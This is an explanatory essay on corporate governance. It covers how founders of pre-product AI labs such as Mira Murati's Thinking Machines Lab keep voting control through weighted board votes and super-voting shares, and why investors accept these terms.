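# Why investors accept founder voting control in AI labs that have no product

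## How control of a venture-backed company is divided

Founders who take venture capital usually give up some of their power to run the company. The founders of a few artificial intelligence companies have given up very little. Thinking Machines Lab was a pre-product lab, meaning an AI company that raises money to do research before it has a product on sale. In 2025 investors put about $2 billion into it, and press reports described terms that let its chief executive outvote the rest of the board. To understand why professional investors would agree to such terms, and who can hold a founder to account afterwards, readers need to know who controls a company and how.

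Private companies rarely publish their investment contracts, so most of what outsiders know about any one lab comes from journalists. However, most venture-backed startups incorporate in Delaware, whose corporate statute is public, and the National Venture Capital Association (NVCA), the US industry's trade body, publishes model contracts. Foley & Lardner's *Breaking Down the October 2, 2025 NVCA Updates* (2025), a law firm's guide, describes these models as the common starting point for US venture financings. They are good evidence of what investors ordinarily ask for, but they don't show what a particular lab signed.

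### Shareholders and the board

Shareholders choose the directors, who run the company together as a board. Under Delaware Code's *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders* and the sections that follow it, shareholders elect directors each year, and the candidates with the most votes win unless the company has adopted another rule. Under *§ 141. Board of directors*, the holders of a majority of the shares can normally remove a director at any time, with or without a reason.

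The board, rather than the shareholders, manages the business, and it acts by majority vote. In *Board Dynamics Over the Startup Life Cycle*, Ewens and Malenko (2020) assembled board records for 7,780 startups. They list a board's decisions as hiring and firing executives, approving large budget items, and deciding whether to start a share issue, a stock market listing, a sale of the company or a liquidation.

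Some decisions need approval from both the board and the shareholders, in a fixed order. One is amending the certificate of incorporation, or charter, which is the founding document that a company files with the state. The board must first approve and recommend the amendment, and then shareholders vote on it, a rule that the Delaware courts restated in 2024 in *Seavitt v. N-able*. Shareholders who want an amendment that the board opposes have to change the board's membership first.

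Another Delaware case shows how much a board majority can start in a single meeting. A director named Bäcker opened the meeting by announcing that he had a two-to-one majority. With his ally's support, he then fired the chief executive, took that job and the finance chief's, ratified a new employment agreement for himself, filled the board seat he had just left, and amended the bylaws, the company's internal rules. The third director dissented, and the parties went on to dispute whether any of these actions were valid.

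### What investors buy

Founders and employees usually hold common stock. Venture investors buy preferred stock, which carries extra rights and which they can convert into common stock. Under NVCA's model charter, the *Amended and Restated Certificate of Incorporation*, preferred shares vote together with common shares on most matters, as if already converted. By default, then, investors who would own a fifth of the company after conversion cast a fifth of the votes.

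The best-known right of preferred stock is the liquidation preference, which entitles its holders to repayment before common stockholders when the company is sold or wound up. Holders of "non-participating" preferred stock receive either their original price (or an agreed multiple of it) or what they would get by converting to common stock, whichever is larger. The NVCA drafters give the example of a company with 100 preferred shares, each with a $1 preference, and 100 common shares. If the company sells for $150, the investors take $100 and the common stockholders $50, although each group owns half the shares. At any price below $100 the investors would take everything, and above $200 they would do better to convert and split the proceeds equally. "Participating" preferred stock is more generous to investors, who would collect the $100 and then share in the rest, receiving $125 of the same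 $150. These rights don't depend on who controls the board, so a founder with voting control can still be paid after the investors.

Investors also negotiate protective provisions, a list of actions that the company may not take without the consent of a stated share of the preferred stock. Business Law Today ranks them among the most heavily negotiated terms that preferred stock carries. The NVCA list includes:

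- selling, merging or winding up the company;
- changing the charter or bylaws (in one version, only where the change harms the preferred stock);
- issuing shares that rank equal to or above the preferred stock;
- paying dividends or buying back shares, with some exceptions;
- borrowing, usually above an agreed amount;
- as an option, changing the size of the board or the number of votes that any director casts.

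Preferred holders can generally give or refuse these consents in their own economic interest, while directors must vote in line with their duties to the company and all its shareholders.

### A veto blocks, a board majority acts

Protective provisions let investors veto a transaction but not start one, which is why Ewens and Malenko treat board seats as a key means of control. Suppose the investors in a lab conclude that its chief executive is failing. They need a majority of the board to appoint a replacement, close a research project or look for a buyer, because none of the provisions listed above gives them that power. If the founder has the majority instead, the investors can block a sale of the company or the issue of new shares that rank ahead of theirs, but they cannot force a sale or stop the founder from spending the money already in the bank.

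A veto can still give existing investors considerable bargaining power, but only when the company needs their consent. A lab that spends heavily must keep raising money, and new investors will usually want preferred shares at least equal to the old ones. The holders of the old shares may be able to block the company from issuing them.

Drag-along rights come closest to an exception. Once certain groups have approved a sale of the company, a drag-along clause requires the other shareholders who signed to go along with it. In NVCA's *Voting Agreement* (2025), those groups can include the preferred holders, the founders and employees who hold common stock, and the board. *Voting Agreement* describes the clause's usual aim as stopping small holders from obstructing a deal that the main parties want, rather than letting investors force a sale on their own. If the board must approve the sale, a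 founder who controls the board can also block the drag-along.

### Seats, observers and information

A majority of directors can make decisions for the board, so founders and investors bargain hard over who fills the seats. The law gives them wide freedom. A Delaware company needs only one director, and Malenko points to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, which raised billions of dollars with its founder as its only director. The average board in Ewens and Malenko's sample had 4.5 members: about two investors, 1.7 executives and 0.8 independent directors. Control usually passed from founders to investors over successive funding rounds.

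The NVCA voting agreement offers a typical set of board seats. One goes to a lead investor's nominee, one to a nominee of the founders and other major common holders who still work at the company, and one to the chief executive. Another can go to an outsider on whom the other directors agree. If the chief executive leaves or loses the job, everyone who signed the agreement must vote to remove that person from the board and elect the successor. A board that can dismiss a founder as chief executive can therefore also trigger the founder's removal as a director. The drafters' notes warn against assigning a seat to a named individual, who may be able to keep it for as long as he or she likes.

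Some investors get a board observer instead of a seat, or in addition to one. An observer attends meetings and receives the directors' papers but has no vote. NVCA's model investors' rights agreement, *Model IRA* (2025), allows the company to exclude an observer from a discussion that would expose trade secrets, weaken legal privilege, cause competitive harm or involve the investor's conflict of interest.

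The same agreement gives larger investors information rights. They receive annual accounts within 180 days of the year's end, quarterly accounts and a statement of who owns what within 45 days of the quarter's end, and the board-approved annual budget. They may inspect the books and question the officers, but the company may withhold whatever it reasonably considers a trade secret. In return, investors waive the right that Delaware law gives shareholders to inspect company records. These terms might give investors a fair picture of a manufacturer, but a pre-product lab's accounts would mostly record spending, and the research results investors would most like to see are the most likely to count as trade secrets.

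Larger investors also get the right to buy enough of any later share issue to keep their percentage, though this right doesn't determine who runs the company. The NVCA notes describe it as a key term that gives investors a negotiating position in future rounds, even though the parties often waive it and negotiate the allocation instead.

### Unequal votes

In Delaware, one vote per share and one vote per director are only defaults.

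Section 212(a) of Delaware's General Corporation Law gives each share one vote "unless otherwise provided in the certificate of incorporation". If the certificate gives any shares more or less than one vote, every reference in the statute to a majority of shares means a majority of the votes. This is the legal basis of the dual-class structure, in which a company has two or more classes of share with different numbers of votes. For example, The Trade Desk, an advertising technology company discussed in a Delaware Court of Chancery case, has publicly traded Class A shares with one vote each and Class B shares with ten.

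Super-voting shares, which carry more than one vote each, let a founder with a minority of the shares hold a majority of the votes. If a founder's shares carry *k* votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder who owns a fraction *f* of all the shares has a majority when *kf* > 1 − *f*, or *f* > 1/(*k* + 1). With ten votes per share, the threshold is one eleventh, so a founder with a little over 9 percent of the company can outvote all the other shareholders together.

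Section 141(d) of the Delaware Code allows a company's certificate of incorporation to give one or more directors "voting powers greater than or less than those of other directors", much as section 212(a) allows shares to carry unequal votes. If the founder has five votes on a five-person board and the other four directors have one each, the founder wins every vote by five to four, even when the others all disagree. A "majority" of directors then means a majority of their votes, and the extra votes also count in committees unless the company provides otherwise. Read literally, this also applies to the quorum, the minimum attendance for a valid meeting, so the founder in this example could form a quorum alone unless the certificate or bylaws required more.

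A company that gives a director extra votes has to put them in its certificate of incorporation. In *Sinchareonkul v. Fahnemann* (Laster, 2015), a director of Sempermed USA challenged two bylaws that gave other directors disproportionate voting power. The law firm Morris James concluded from the case, in *Court Of Chancery Explains Hierarchy Of Corporate Legal Principles* (2015), that a director's extra tie-breaking vote is valid only if it is in the certificate. This requirement protects a founder who holds a weighted vote, because removing the vote from the certificate first takes a board resolution, which the founder can defeat while still on the board.

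### Why secure control takes both layers

A weighted board vote lasts only while the founder stays on the board, so it gives little protection to a founder whom the shareholders can remove. Suppose a founder has five of the nine board votes and owns 30 percent of the shares, at one vote each, and holds a seat that all shareholders fill together. The owners of the other 70 percent cannot outvote the founder at a board meeting, but if they act together they can remove the founder as a director, without giving a reason, and elect someone else.

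Founders can protect their control in several ways. Super-voting shares can give a founder a majority of the shareholder vote. The certificate of incorporation can also reserve the founder's board seat for one class of stock, and under section 141(k) of Delaware's corporation law, only that class can then remove its director without cause. A founder who owns most of the class can therefore be removed only for cause, which according to the NVCA notes takes a majority of all the shares that vote for directors. Founders can also gain control of other shareholders' votes through voting agreements or proxies, which are authorizations to vote someone else's shares. Proxies are less secure because, under section 212, they lapse after three years unless they provide for a longer term, and a shareholder can revoke one unless it is expressly irrevocable and its holder has a sufficient legal interest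 to support it.

A founder who holds a majority of the shareholder votes still needs the board to control the company. For example, a founder might have 60 percent of the votes and sit on a board of five directors with one vote each. The other four are a colleague, two directors elected by the preferred stockholders, and an outsider acceptable to both sides. If the outsider joins the investors' directors, they can fire the founder as chief executive by three votes to two. The founder cannot then remove the investors' directors without cause, because only the preferred stockholders can do that, and a voting agreement may require the founder to vote to keep the outsider too.

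A founder has control if they can decide shareholder votes, board votes or both, but that control is secure only if they can decide both. Experienced parties therefore bargain over both. At Allegro, which raised money from the investment firms North Bridge and Tudor in 2007, the founder, Klaassen, and the investors shared control of both the board and the shareholder vote, according to the Delaware Court of Chancery.

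### What investors know at the seed stage

A seed round is a startup's first substantial sale of shares to outside investors. It normally comes before the company has revenue or a finished product, so investors have to judge the company by the founders' careers, the early staff, a plan and perhaps a prototype. Ewens and Malenko observe that the gap between what the founder knows and what investors know is often widest at this stage, when the business also depends most on the founder's skill. Some theories of financial contracting treat that gap as a reason to leave the founder in charge, provided the two sides want roughly the same thing, because investors would be making decisions with less knowledge. But investors are also setting the terms of control when they have the least evidence of how the founder will use it.

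## The terms reported at Thinking Machines Lab and similar labs

Thinking Machines Lab had less to show investors than most seed-stage startups. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, launched it in February 2025 and had raised $2 billion by July without a product or revenue. *Mira Murati’s record-breaking $2 billion seed round made the impossible possible* (Hinchliffe, 2025) called the sum a record for a seed round. Investors could judge little besides Murati's career and the people who had joined her. At OpenAI she had led the development of ChatGPT, the image generator DALL-E and the coding system Codex, according to Maginative's trade-press article *Former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati Raises $2B for Thinking Machines*.

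### The 2025 round

Early reports valued the lab at $10 billion, and reports of the closing valued it at $12 billion. SiliconANGLE's *Thinking Machines, led by former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati, raises $2B* (2025) treated the difference as a rise in price during the talks. Bloomberg Law's *Murati’s Thinking Machines Raises Cash at $10 Billion Valuation* (2025) supports a simpler explanation, because it cites people familiar with the deal who gave $10 billion as the value before the investment. Adding the investors' $2 billion gives $12 billion. On those figures, the new investors together bought about a sixth of the company.

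The lab announced on July 15 that the round had closed. Andreessen Horowitz, one of the largest venture capital firms in Silicon Valley, led it. Reuters' *Mira Murati's AI startup Thinking Machines raises $2 billion in a16z-led round* lists the other investors as the chipmakers Nvidia and AMD, the venture firm Accel, the software company ServiceNow, the network equipment maker Cisco and the trading firm Jane Street. Some of these companies could also sell to or buy from an AI lab, so they may have invested for reasons besides the return on their shares.

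It is unclear how much investors learned about the lab's plans. Maginative cites people familiar with the deal who say some funds declined to invest because Murati's pitch included nothing about products or finances. The fullest public account comes from a small investor, the government of Albania, Murati's country of origin. It committed $10 million, which required amending the national budget. The finance minister, Petrit Malaj, explained the purchase to a parliamentary committee in June 2025.

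Malaj's speech to the committee appears in A2 CNN's *Ahead of the 2025 budget amendment, Minister Malaj presents the normative act* (2025). He said that the lab had about 30 researchers and engineers and would build AI that combines text, images, sound and interaction, starting with open-source models and later moving to its own. He said it had secured $1.7 billion of its $2 billion target and might one day be worth more than $50 billion. He added that Apple, Amazon, Meta or Nvidia might buy it for its staff or intellectual property. He did not mention votes or board seats. The speech is an imperfect guide to Murati's pitch, because Malaj did not say where his information came from and named the venture firm Sequoia as a backer, though it is not on Reuters' list.

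When the seed round closed, Murati promised a first product within months, McKay reported in *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines Lab Raises $2B Seed Round*. That summer she reminded her staff that the company had not yet built one, two people who saw the message told The Information, a technology news site.

### A board vote that outweighs all the others

Most of what outsiders know about control of Thinking Machines Lab comes from one article. Around the start of May 2025, about ten weeks before the funding round closed, The Information reported on documents that potential investors had received. The terms gave Murati a board vote equal to those of all other directors combined, plus one. Citing the same reporting, Garfinkle (2025) wrote in *The new extreme in ‘founder friendly’ deals* that the founding team would also hold super-voting shares with 100 times the weight of standard shares. The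 lab declined to comment to Garfinkle, and Andreessen Horowitz did not reply.

The Information described special founder shares as common at sought-after startups but the board vote as unusual. In a newsletter after the first article, it wrote that lawyers called this level of control unprecedented. The lawyers were presumably talking about venture-backed startups, since the Sempermed USA case shows that unequal director votes are not new.

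On the reported terms, Murati could dismiss an executive or approve a budget even if every other director objected. This is more power than the veto described in the newsletter, which covers decisions such as accepting an acquisition offer, firing executives and approving their pay. Garfinkle points out that she might be able to abstain, but nothing in the reports suggests that she would have to.

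If there are *n* other directors with one vote each, Murati has *n* + 1 of the 2*n* + 1 votes.

| Directors, including Murati | Votes of the other directors | Murati's votes | Murati's share of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 56% |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | 54% |
| 9 | 8 | 9 | 53% |

Murati's share of the votes falls towards one half as the board grows but never reaches it, because her votes grow too. A fixed number would protect her less. A founder with a fixed five votes could outvote four other directors but would tie with five and lose to six. Greg Sands, the founder of the venture firm Costanoa Ventures, told Garfinkle that the term solves this problem. Investors add directors as a company raises more rounds, until they may outnumber everyone else on the board. Under the reported formula, they could not outvote Murati no matter how many directors they added.

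A bare majority of board votes would not be enough for decisions that require a supermajority. If the certificate of incorporation required two thirds of the board's votes to approve a sale, then on any board of three or more, Murati could block the sale alone but would need at least one other director's vote to approve it. Investors who wanted a say in particular decisions could have asked for a rule like this, but the reports do not mention one.

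### One hundred votes per share

If the founding team's shares carry 100 votes each and every other share carries one, the team has a majority of shareholder votes when it holds just over 1/101 of the shares, or about 1 percent. In a company with 100 million shares, a team that owned one million would cast 100 million votes against 99 million. With ten votes per share, the team would need about 9 percent.

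At first the choice between ten votes per share and 100 makes little difference, since founders usually own far more than the 9 percent of shares they need for a majority with ten votes each. Suppose that a founding team starts with half the shares and that each later round sells a sixth of the enlarged company, about what investors bought at Thinking Machines in 2025. The team would lose its voting majority in the tenth round with ten votes per share, and in the twenty-second with 100.

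Few startups raise money that often, so the higher multiple is most useful to founders who sell their own shares. If shares lose their extra votes when they change hands, a team that owned half the company could sell about 80 percent of its holding and keep control with ten votes per share. With 100 votes, it could sell almost 98 percent. The founders would then control the company with little of their own money at stake.

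These calculations treat the founding team as a single voter. The reports say that the team, not Murati alone, holds the 100-vote shares, but they do not say how the team divides them. *Thinking Machines*, a page on the website of Lightspeed, another investor in the round, lists six co-founders: Murati, John Schulman, Barret Zoph, Lilian Weng, Andrew Tulloch and Luke Metz. Three of the six have since left. If all six hold the same kind of share, the extra votes give them an advantage over investors but not over one another. Murati could decide a shareholder vote alone only if she owned slightly more than half of the team's shares. If the team owned 60 percent of the company and she owned 20 percent, she would have about a third of the votes and her co-founders about two thirds.

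In that case Murati's co-founders might have enough votes to remove her from the board, which would also end her weighted vote. They could prevent this by giving her their proxies or by signing an agreement to keep her on the board. No published report appears to describe either arrangement at Thinking Machines. It is also unclear whether the weighted vote belongs to Murati personally or to whoever is chief executive, and whether it ever expires.

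### What remains unconfirmed

The documents that reporters saw described a deal still under negotiation, so its terms could have changed before closing. Maginative's later article describes Murati as having more board votes than all the other directors combined. The term may have survived, or the article may only repeat the first report.

The certificate of incorporation would show whether Thinking Machines adopted the reported voting terms. If it is a Delaware company, the certificate has to include the weighted vote, and anyone can order a copy from the state. No copy seems to have been published, so nobody outside the deal can say with confidence that the final certificate matches the reported terms.

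The reports also do not describe any liquidation preference, protective provisions or board seats that the investors kept. If the investors got the usual protective provisions, they could veto some decisions despite Murati's weighted vote, but without those provisions they would have almost no formal power over her.

A later round could change the terms again. Garfinkle expects investors to bring back traditional governance when a company with such terms performs poorly. However, Thinking Machines has still appeared to attract willing investors. The Information's *Thinking Machines Lab In Talks to Raise Billions* described talks on a new round at a valuation of at least $40 billion.

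### The wider bundle of founder terms

Lawyers who negotiate these deals see much more of the terms than reporters do. In May 2026 the US law firm Goodwin listed the terms that founders were seeking in the most competitive AI financings in *When Everyone Wants In*. According to the firm, none of the terms is new by itself, but founders now ask for them more often, in earlier rounds and several at a time.

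The first group of terms gives founders a majority of the board seats, the right to choose who fills them, or extra votes attached to the seats they hold. Goodwin adds that these rights do not require the founder to keep working at the company. A founder could therefore stop running the company and still control the board that supervises the next chief executive. In the NVCA voting agreement, by contrast, the chief executive's seat goes with the job.

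Founders also receive super-voting shares, typically with ten votes each. The 100 votes per share reported at Thinking Machines are ten times the usual number, even among the most sought-after companies.

Some founders obtain vetoes that work like investors' protective provisions but belong to the common stock. They can cover acquisitions, future funding rounds, changes in the company's direction, and the hiring and firing of executives. Founders use these vetoes as shareholders rather than as directors. Goodwin notes that this reduces concerns about fiduciary duty, the legal duty of directors and controlling shareholders to act loyally and with care for the company and its shareholders. The vetoes are often narrower than those investors normally get, but it is unusual for common stock to have them at all.

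The last governance term weakens the investors' own vetoes by letting them block only sales that would return less than an agreed multiple of their money, rather than any sale. If they have put in $100 million and the multiple is two, they could stop a sale that would pay them $150 million but not one that would pay them $200 million, even if they believed that the company would soon be worth ten times as much. The clause protects them from a sale at a low price, but an early sale could still cost them the enormous return they hoped for when they bought shares.

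Goodwin's list also includes financial terms:

- scheduled opportunities for founders to sell some of their shares, often timed to reduce their tax;
- preferred stock for founders, which makes those sales easier, often with the company and the investors waiving in advance their right to buy the shares first;
- two funding rounds in a single closing, with a higher price for the second one already agreed.

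Founders who sell shares early but keep their voting majority bear less of the financial loss from their own mistakes. Agreeing on two funding rounds at once also gives investors one fewer chance to review the founders' progress and ask for different terms.

Goodwin names no deals with these terms and gives no counts, so its list is good evidence that founders ask for them but doesn't show how often they get them. The firm stresses that the shift affects a narrow part of the market and that standard terms, including strong protective provisions for investors, remain the norm elsewhere. It also warns that terms from famous deals tend to spread because founders and their lawyers cite them as precedents. The founders of Google, Facebook and Snap also won lasting control, but Goodwin says their bargaining power peaked when their companies went public. For founders of the most sought-after AI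 companies, it now peaks at the first institutional round or even earlier.

### What is known about other labs

Thinking Machines is one of many new research-led AI labs. Radical Ventures, a venture firm that backs many AI companies, counts more than 40, which have together raised over $40 billion, often starting with a round of $1 billion or more. Very little is public about who controls these labs.

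The closest known match to Murati's board vote is at an unnamed defence AI startup. Sands told The Information that he had seen a similar arrangement there within the previous month, while the startup was raising money. He told Garfinkle that he had never come across one before in 25 years of investing. Both articles rely on Sands, so they describe only one other case, and neither establishes whether the startup closed its round on those terms.

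Nnamdi Okike, a co-founder of the venture firm 645 Ventures, told Garfinkle that the weighted vote was quite rare and unlikely to spread because investors would not agree to it. But the lawyers who spoke to The Information thought it might be becoming more mainstream. A year later, Goodwin's list of commonly negotiated terms included "super-voting rights attached to founder-held seats". That supports the lawyers' view, at least for the few companies that investors compete hardest to back.

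The best-documented comparison is SpaceX, which already has products and now includes Elon Musk's AI business. SpaceX has told investors that nobody can remove Musk as chief executive or chairman without his consent, according to Reuters reporting quoted in Open MIC's *Investor Brief*. His control depends on shares with ten votes each. Open MIC, a nonprofit that campaigns on the governance of technology companies, opposes such structures, but here it relies on the company's own statement to investors. SpaceX made that statement because it was preparing to list its shares, and private labs have no such reason to disclose their terms.

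For most of those labs, the public information is almost entirely about funding. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, announced Safe Superintelligence in June 2024. Radical Ventures reports that the company raised $1 billion within four months and reached a valuation of $32 billion less than a year after that, still without a public roadmap. AMI Labs, which works on models that predict how an environment will change, has also raised at least $1 billion in one round. Radical Ventures' overview does not cover votes or board seats at either company.

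Two former Google DeepMind researchers started Reflection AI, which had raised $130 million by March 2025. Bloomberg Law's *Ex-DeepMind Researchers’ New Startup Aims for Superintelligence* (2025) reports a $25 million seed round led by Sequoia and CRV and a $105 million second round led by Lightspeed and CRV. No control terms seem to be public for Reflection or for two other recent labs, Periodic Labs and Humans&.

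None of these companies is known to have published its terms, and a founder with tight control of a private company has no need to disclose it, so a lack of reports does not show that a company's terms are ordinary. The few terms that reach the press are likely to be more extreme than average, because journalists have more reason to write about an unusual contract than a standard one. Goodwin's remark that standard terms remain the norm concerns venture deals as a whole and does not show what is normal among labs that raise $1 billion before they have a product.

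Ineffable Intelligence may be the easiest of these labs to check, because British companies must file the names of their directors and of anyone with significant control, which includes anyone with more than a quarter of the shares or votes. David Silver, who previously led reinforcement learning research at Google DeepMind, runs the company from London. It raised $1.1 billion in April 2026, and The Next Web's *Ineffable Intelligence names six cofounders, Fortune reports* puts its valuation at $5 billion, again with no product. According to The Next Web, the filings show that a Canadian entrepreneur, George Rose, incorporated the company in November 2025 and that Silver became a director in January 2026. Rose stopped being a person with significant control in February and left the board in July.

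The filings in that account identify directors and a former controller, but they do not show whether Silver's shares carry extra votes or whether his vote on the board is weighted. Any unequal share votes should appear in the company's articles of association, the British counterpart of a Delaware certificate and bylaws, which are also filed publicly.

The British government is one of Ineffable's investors. Sovereign AI (2026), the state fund that invested alongside the British Business Bank, praised Silver's record and the speed of the deal in its announcement. Like Malaj's speech in Albania, the announcement does not mention control. Both governments used public money to buy shares in a pre-product lab and publicly explained why they believed in the founder, but did not explain what power they would have if that belief proved wrong.

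## The view that founders could simply demand it

The simplest explanation for the terms at Thinking Machines is that Murati could insist on them. If enough investors wanted shares, the lab could replace any who objected. On this view, investors only had to prefer owning part of the lab without control to owning none of it, even if they didn't believe founder control was good for them.

### Much capital and few founders

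Few people in 2025 had led work on the most advanced AI models, and investors competed for those who had. In *VCs Are Giving AI Founders Ever More Leverage* (Palazzolo), venture capitalists described investors "pulling out all the stops" to get founders to take their money, especially founders who had been executives at OpenAI and Anthropic. These founders also had well-paid alternatives to starting a company. The Information reported that Meta offered large pay packages to several Thinking Machines researchers in the summer of 2025, and that all of them declined. When some of the lab's staff left for OpenAI in January 2026, *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati’s $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) described the departures as part of a "cutthroat struggle for AI talent".

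Goodwin cites a PitchBook estimate that private capital funds held a record $4.63 trillion of unspent money in mid-2025. Many of these funds had little time left to invest it. The firm adds that the chance to buy a meaningful stake in a leading AI company may last only months, so a fund that holds out for better terms risks getting nothing. The $4.63 trillion overstates the competition for any one lab, though, because it covers private funds of every kind, not only those that back startups.

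Greg Sands, the venture investor who had seen a similar board vote at a defence startup, told Garfinkle that this was "a moment of extreme leverage". He attributed this to Murati's ability and the size of the opportunity in AI. Don Butler of Thomvest Ventures said that only proven, repeat entrepreneurs could get so much control over a board.

The sums support Sands's view. *The oxymoron of Mira Murati's reported $2 billion seed round* (Garfinkle, 2025) cites a Business Insider report that Murati had doubled the amount she was seeking, which founders rarely do unless investors are keen. By then, the largest seed round completed in 2025 was $200 million, and the largest in 2015 had been $50 million.

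The minimum investment in Thinking Machines was reportedly $50 million. A Business Insider article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation noted that this would use up much or all of a typical seed investor's fund, and attributed the high minimum to enthusiasm for AI and the scarcity of qualified founders. At a $12 billion valuation, $50 million buys about 0.4 percent of the company. An investor of that size could hardly expect to renegotiate the board's voting rules, and had to either accept the terms agreed to by the lead investor, Andreessen Horowitz, or not invest.

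All this makes it plausible that Murati had leverage, but the argument is circular if the main evidence of a founder's leverage is the unusual terms she obtained. A proper test has to measure bargaining power separately from the terms and check whether founders with more of it get more control.

### Evidence from 7,780 startup boards

Ewens and Malenko ran such a test on US startups financed between 2002 and 2017. Their main source was Form D, which companies file with the US securities regulator when they sell shares privately. The form lists each company's directors. Ewens and Malenko combined it with a commercial database and sorted the remaining directors by hand into executives, investors and independents. They count a board as founder-controlled when executives hold most of the seats, investor-controlled when investors' representatives do, and shared when neither side has a majority.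 On a shared board, an independent director usually has the deciding vote.

After the first financing, founders controlled the board at 47 percent of the startups. After the second, shared control was the most common arrangement, at 36 percent. By the fourth, investors controlled the board at 62 percent. Founder control at a first round is therefore ordinary, but Murati's reported vote was unusual because later rounds could not reduce it.

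Founders' shrinking ownership explains part of this shift, but Ewens and Malenko still find the shift after controlling for ownership. They draw on three theories to explain the rest. Two would favour founder control early on even if founders had no special leverage, because control encourages founders to commit their effort to the company and lets them act on knowledge that investors lack. In the third, investors who expect to disagree with a founder later may refuse to invest without control, so a founder who badly needs their capital has to give up control. If that is right, founders should keep more control when they need investors less or have more investors to choose from.

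The trend fits this prediction. Investors controlled the board after the second round at 60 percent of startups first financed in 2003, but at only about 25 percent of those first financed in 2013. Founder control almost doubled, while shared control changed little. Over the same period, mutual funds, hedge funds and sovereign wealth funds began to buy startup shares directly, which gave founders more sources of money.

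Much else changed between 2003 and 2013, so Ewens and Malenko also looked for an event that altered founders' need for capital and little else. They chose the 2006 launch of Amazon's cloud computing service, which let internet startups rent computers instead of buying them. Using startups financed up to 2010, they compared how board control at the first venture round changed in the industries that benefited most and in the others. In the industries that benefited most, founder control rose by 6.7 percentage points relative to the others, from an average of 36 percent. Investor control fell by 7.3 points, from an average of 29 percent.

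This result could also mean that investors stopped wanting control, rather than lost the power to demand it, because cheaper startups had led them to make small investments in many companies. Ewens and Malenko repeated the comparison using only boards with at least one investor director, and the results barely changed. This rules out the explanation that investors had just stopped taking seats, although those who took a seat may still have cared less about having a majority.

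The paper then measures bargaining power in three ways. Its preferred measure is the average stake that investors received in early rounds across an industry in the previous year. Investors who get a larger share of each company for their money are presumably in a stronger position. The table shows how board control after the first round differed from periods when investors' bargaining power was in the middle half of its range.

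| Investors' bargaining power | Founder control | Investor control |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest quarter | 7 points higher | 5 points lower |
| Strongest quarter | 13 points lower | 11 points higher |
| *Average across the sample* | *46%* | *21%* |

The other two measures were the amount of venture capital waiting to be invested in a region and the number of acquisitions in an industry, since a founder who can sell the company depends less on another funding round. Both gave noisier results in broadly the same direction. None of these regressions controls for calendar year, so the measures may partly reflect other changes over the same period.

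This is good evidence that bargaining power affects who controls startups in general, but weaker evidence about a lab like Thinking Machines. The median startup in the sample raised $13 million over its recorded life, and Thinking Machines raised about 150 times that in one round. Ewens and Malenko also count board seats rather than votes, so they would class a board of Murati and four investors as investor-controlled even if she could outvote all four.

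### From the stock market listing to the first round

Before the AI boom, technology founders used their leverage to keep voting control when their companies first sold shares to the public. Google listed in 2004 with a class of shares that gave its founders ten votes per share, and Facebook did the same in 2012. Snap went further in 2017 and sold shares with no votes to the public. Investors bought the shares anyway, so later founders could point to successful companies whose shareholders had accepted founder control.

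*The Rise of Dual-Class Stock IPOs* (Aggarwal, Eldar and colleagues, 2021) examines why dual-class listings became more common. The legal website freewritings.law (2021) puts its sample at 5,760 companies that listed between 1994 and 2019, of which 614 had a dual-class structure. Founder-controlled dual-class companies made up 3 percent of listings from 1994 to 2006 and 19 percent from 2017 to 2019. Dual-class listings controlled by anyone else, such as a parent company, did not become noticeably more common.

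The paper's explanation is that a founder with access to private money can refuse to list on unattractive terms. When more venture capital was available in an industry before a listing, founders were more likely to keep control, and the gap between their share of the votes and their share of the company was wider. No such pattern appeared where a parent company or a private equity firm was in control. This fits the explanation, because those owners don't normally raise money from outside private investors and so gain little when it is plentiful. If unequal votes had merely been fashionable in years when money was plentiful, they should have spread among these companies too.

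Cloud computing had a similar effect. After 2006, founders in the industries that benefited most from it became more likely to keep voting control when their companies listed. Veeva, a software company, is an extreme example. It raised only $7 million of venture capital and was worth $4.4 billion shortly after it listed in 2013 with two classes of shares. Aggarwal and colleagues also found that founders with more bargaining power were less likely to accept a clause that would end their extra votes.

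In most of these companies, the founders won their extra votes late. A study of the certificates of incorporation of 56 large startups found that about 80 percent had created their dual-class structure while preparing to list. If Goodwin is right that founders' leverage now peaks at the first round, that is a real change.

One likely reason for the change is that founders no longer need the stock market to raise very large sums. Google raised about $1.7 billion when it listed, less than Thinking Machines raised in its first round. A lab also raises its first round before it has had time to disappoint investors. In January 2026, after Murati had dismissed a co-founder and several researchers had left, The Decoder's *Thinking Machines could face tough questions from investors after talent exodus* suggested that a planned round at a $50 billion valuation might be in jeopardy. A founder who expects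 such setbacks has good reason to secure voting control at the start.

Founders who get control at the start also tend to keep it, because few contracts transfer it to investors automatically. Ewens and Malenko cite a study by Kaplan and Strömberg of 213 venture contracts, only one of which made board control depend on the company's financial results. Investors who want control back usually have to bargain for it when the company next needs money.

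However, Anthropic, the best-known AI lab to come out of OpenAI, doesn't fit Goodwin's timing. Its founders had raised $124 million by May 2021, but their first extra votes came only five years later, as the company prepared for a stock market listing, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. Dina (2026) reported in *Anthropic plans supervoting shares for its founders* that Dario Amodei, the chief executive, owned only about 2 percent of the company by then. Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares that would give the seven co-founders collective control of most votes, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*,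 counted five classes of common stock in the company's filing, only one of which was for sale.

Part of this story supports the bargaining view. In 2021, before ChatGPT existed, former OpenAI executives could not raise nearly as much money as Murati later did. But Anthropic went on to raise far larger sums from eager investors, and its founders still did not take extra votes until the listing, so founders with the leverage to ask for control evidently don't always ask for it. Anthropic's founders may have felt less need for extra votes because a separate trust could elect some of the company's directors.

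### Investors who declined and a lab that needs billions

Some funds turned Thinking Machines down, so fear of missing out was not enough to make every fund invest. According to Maginative, they objected to the lack of a product and financial plans, and nobody has reported that a fund declined because of the voting terms. The refusals are also compatible with the bargaining view, because a founder needs only enough willing investors to fill the round. At the $50 million minimum, this round needed at most forty. Those who invested were probably the most optimistic about the lab, and so the least likely to refuse because of the voting terms.

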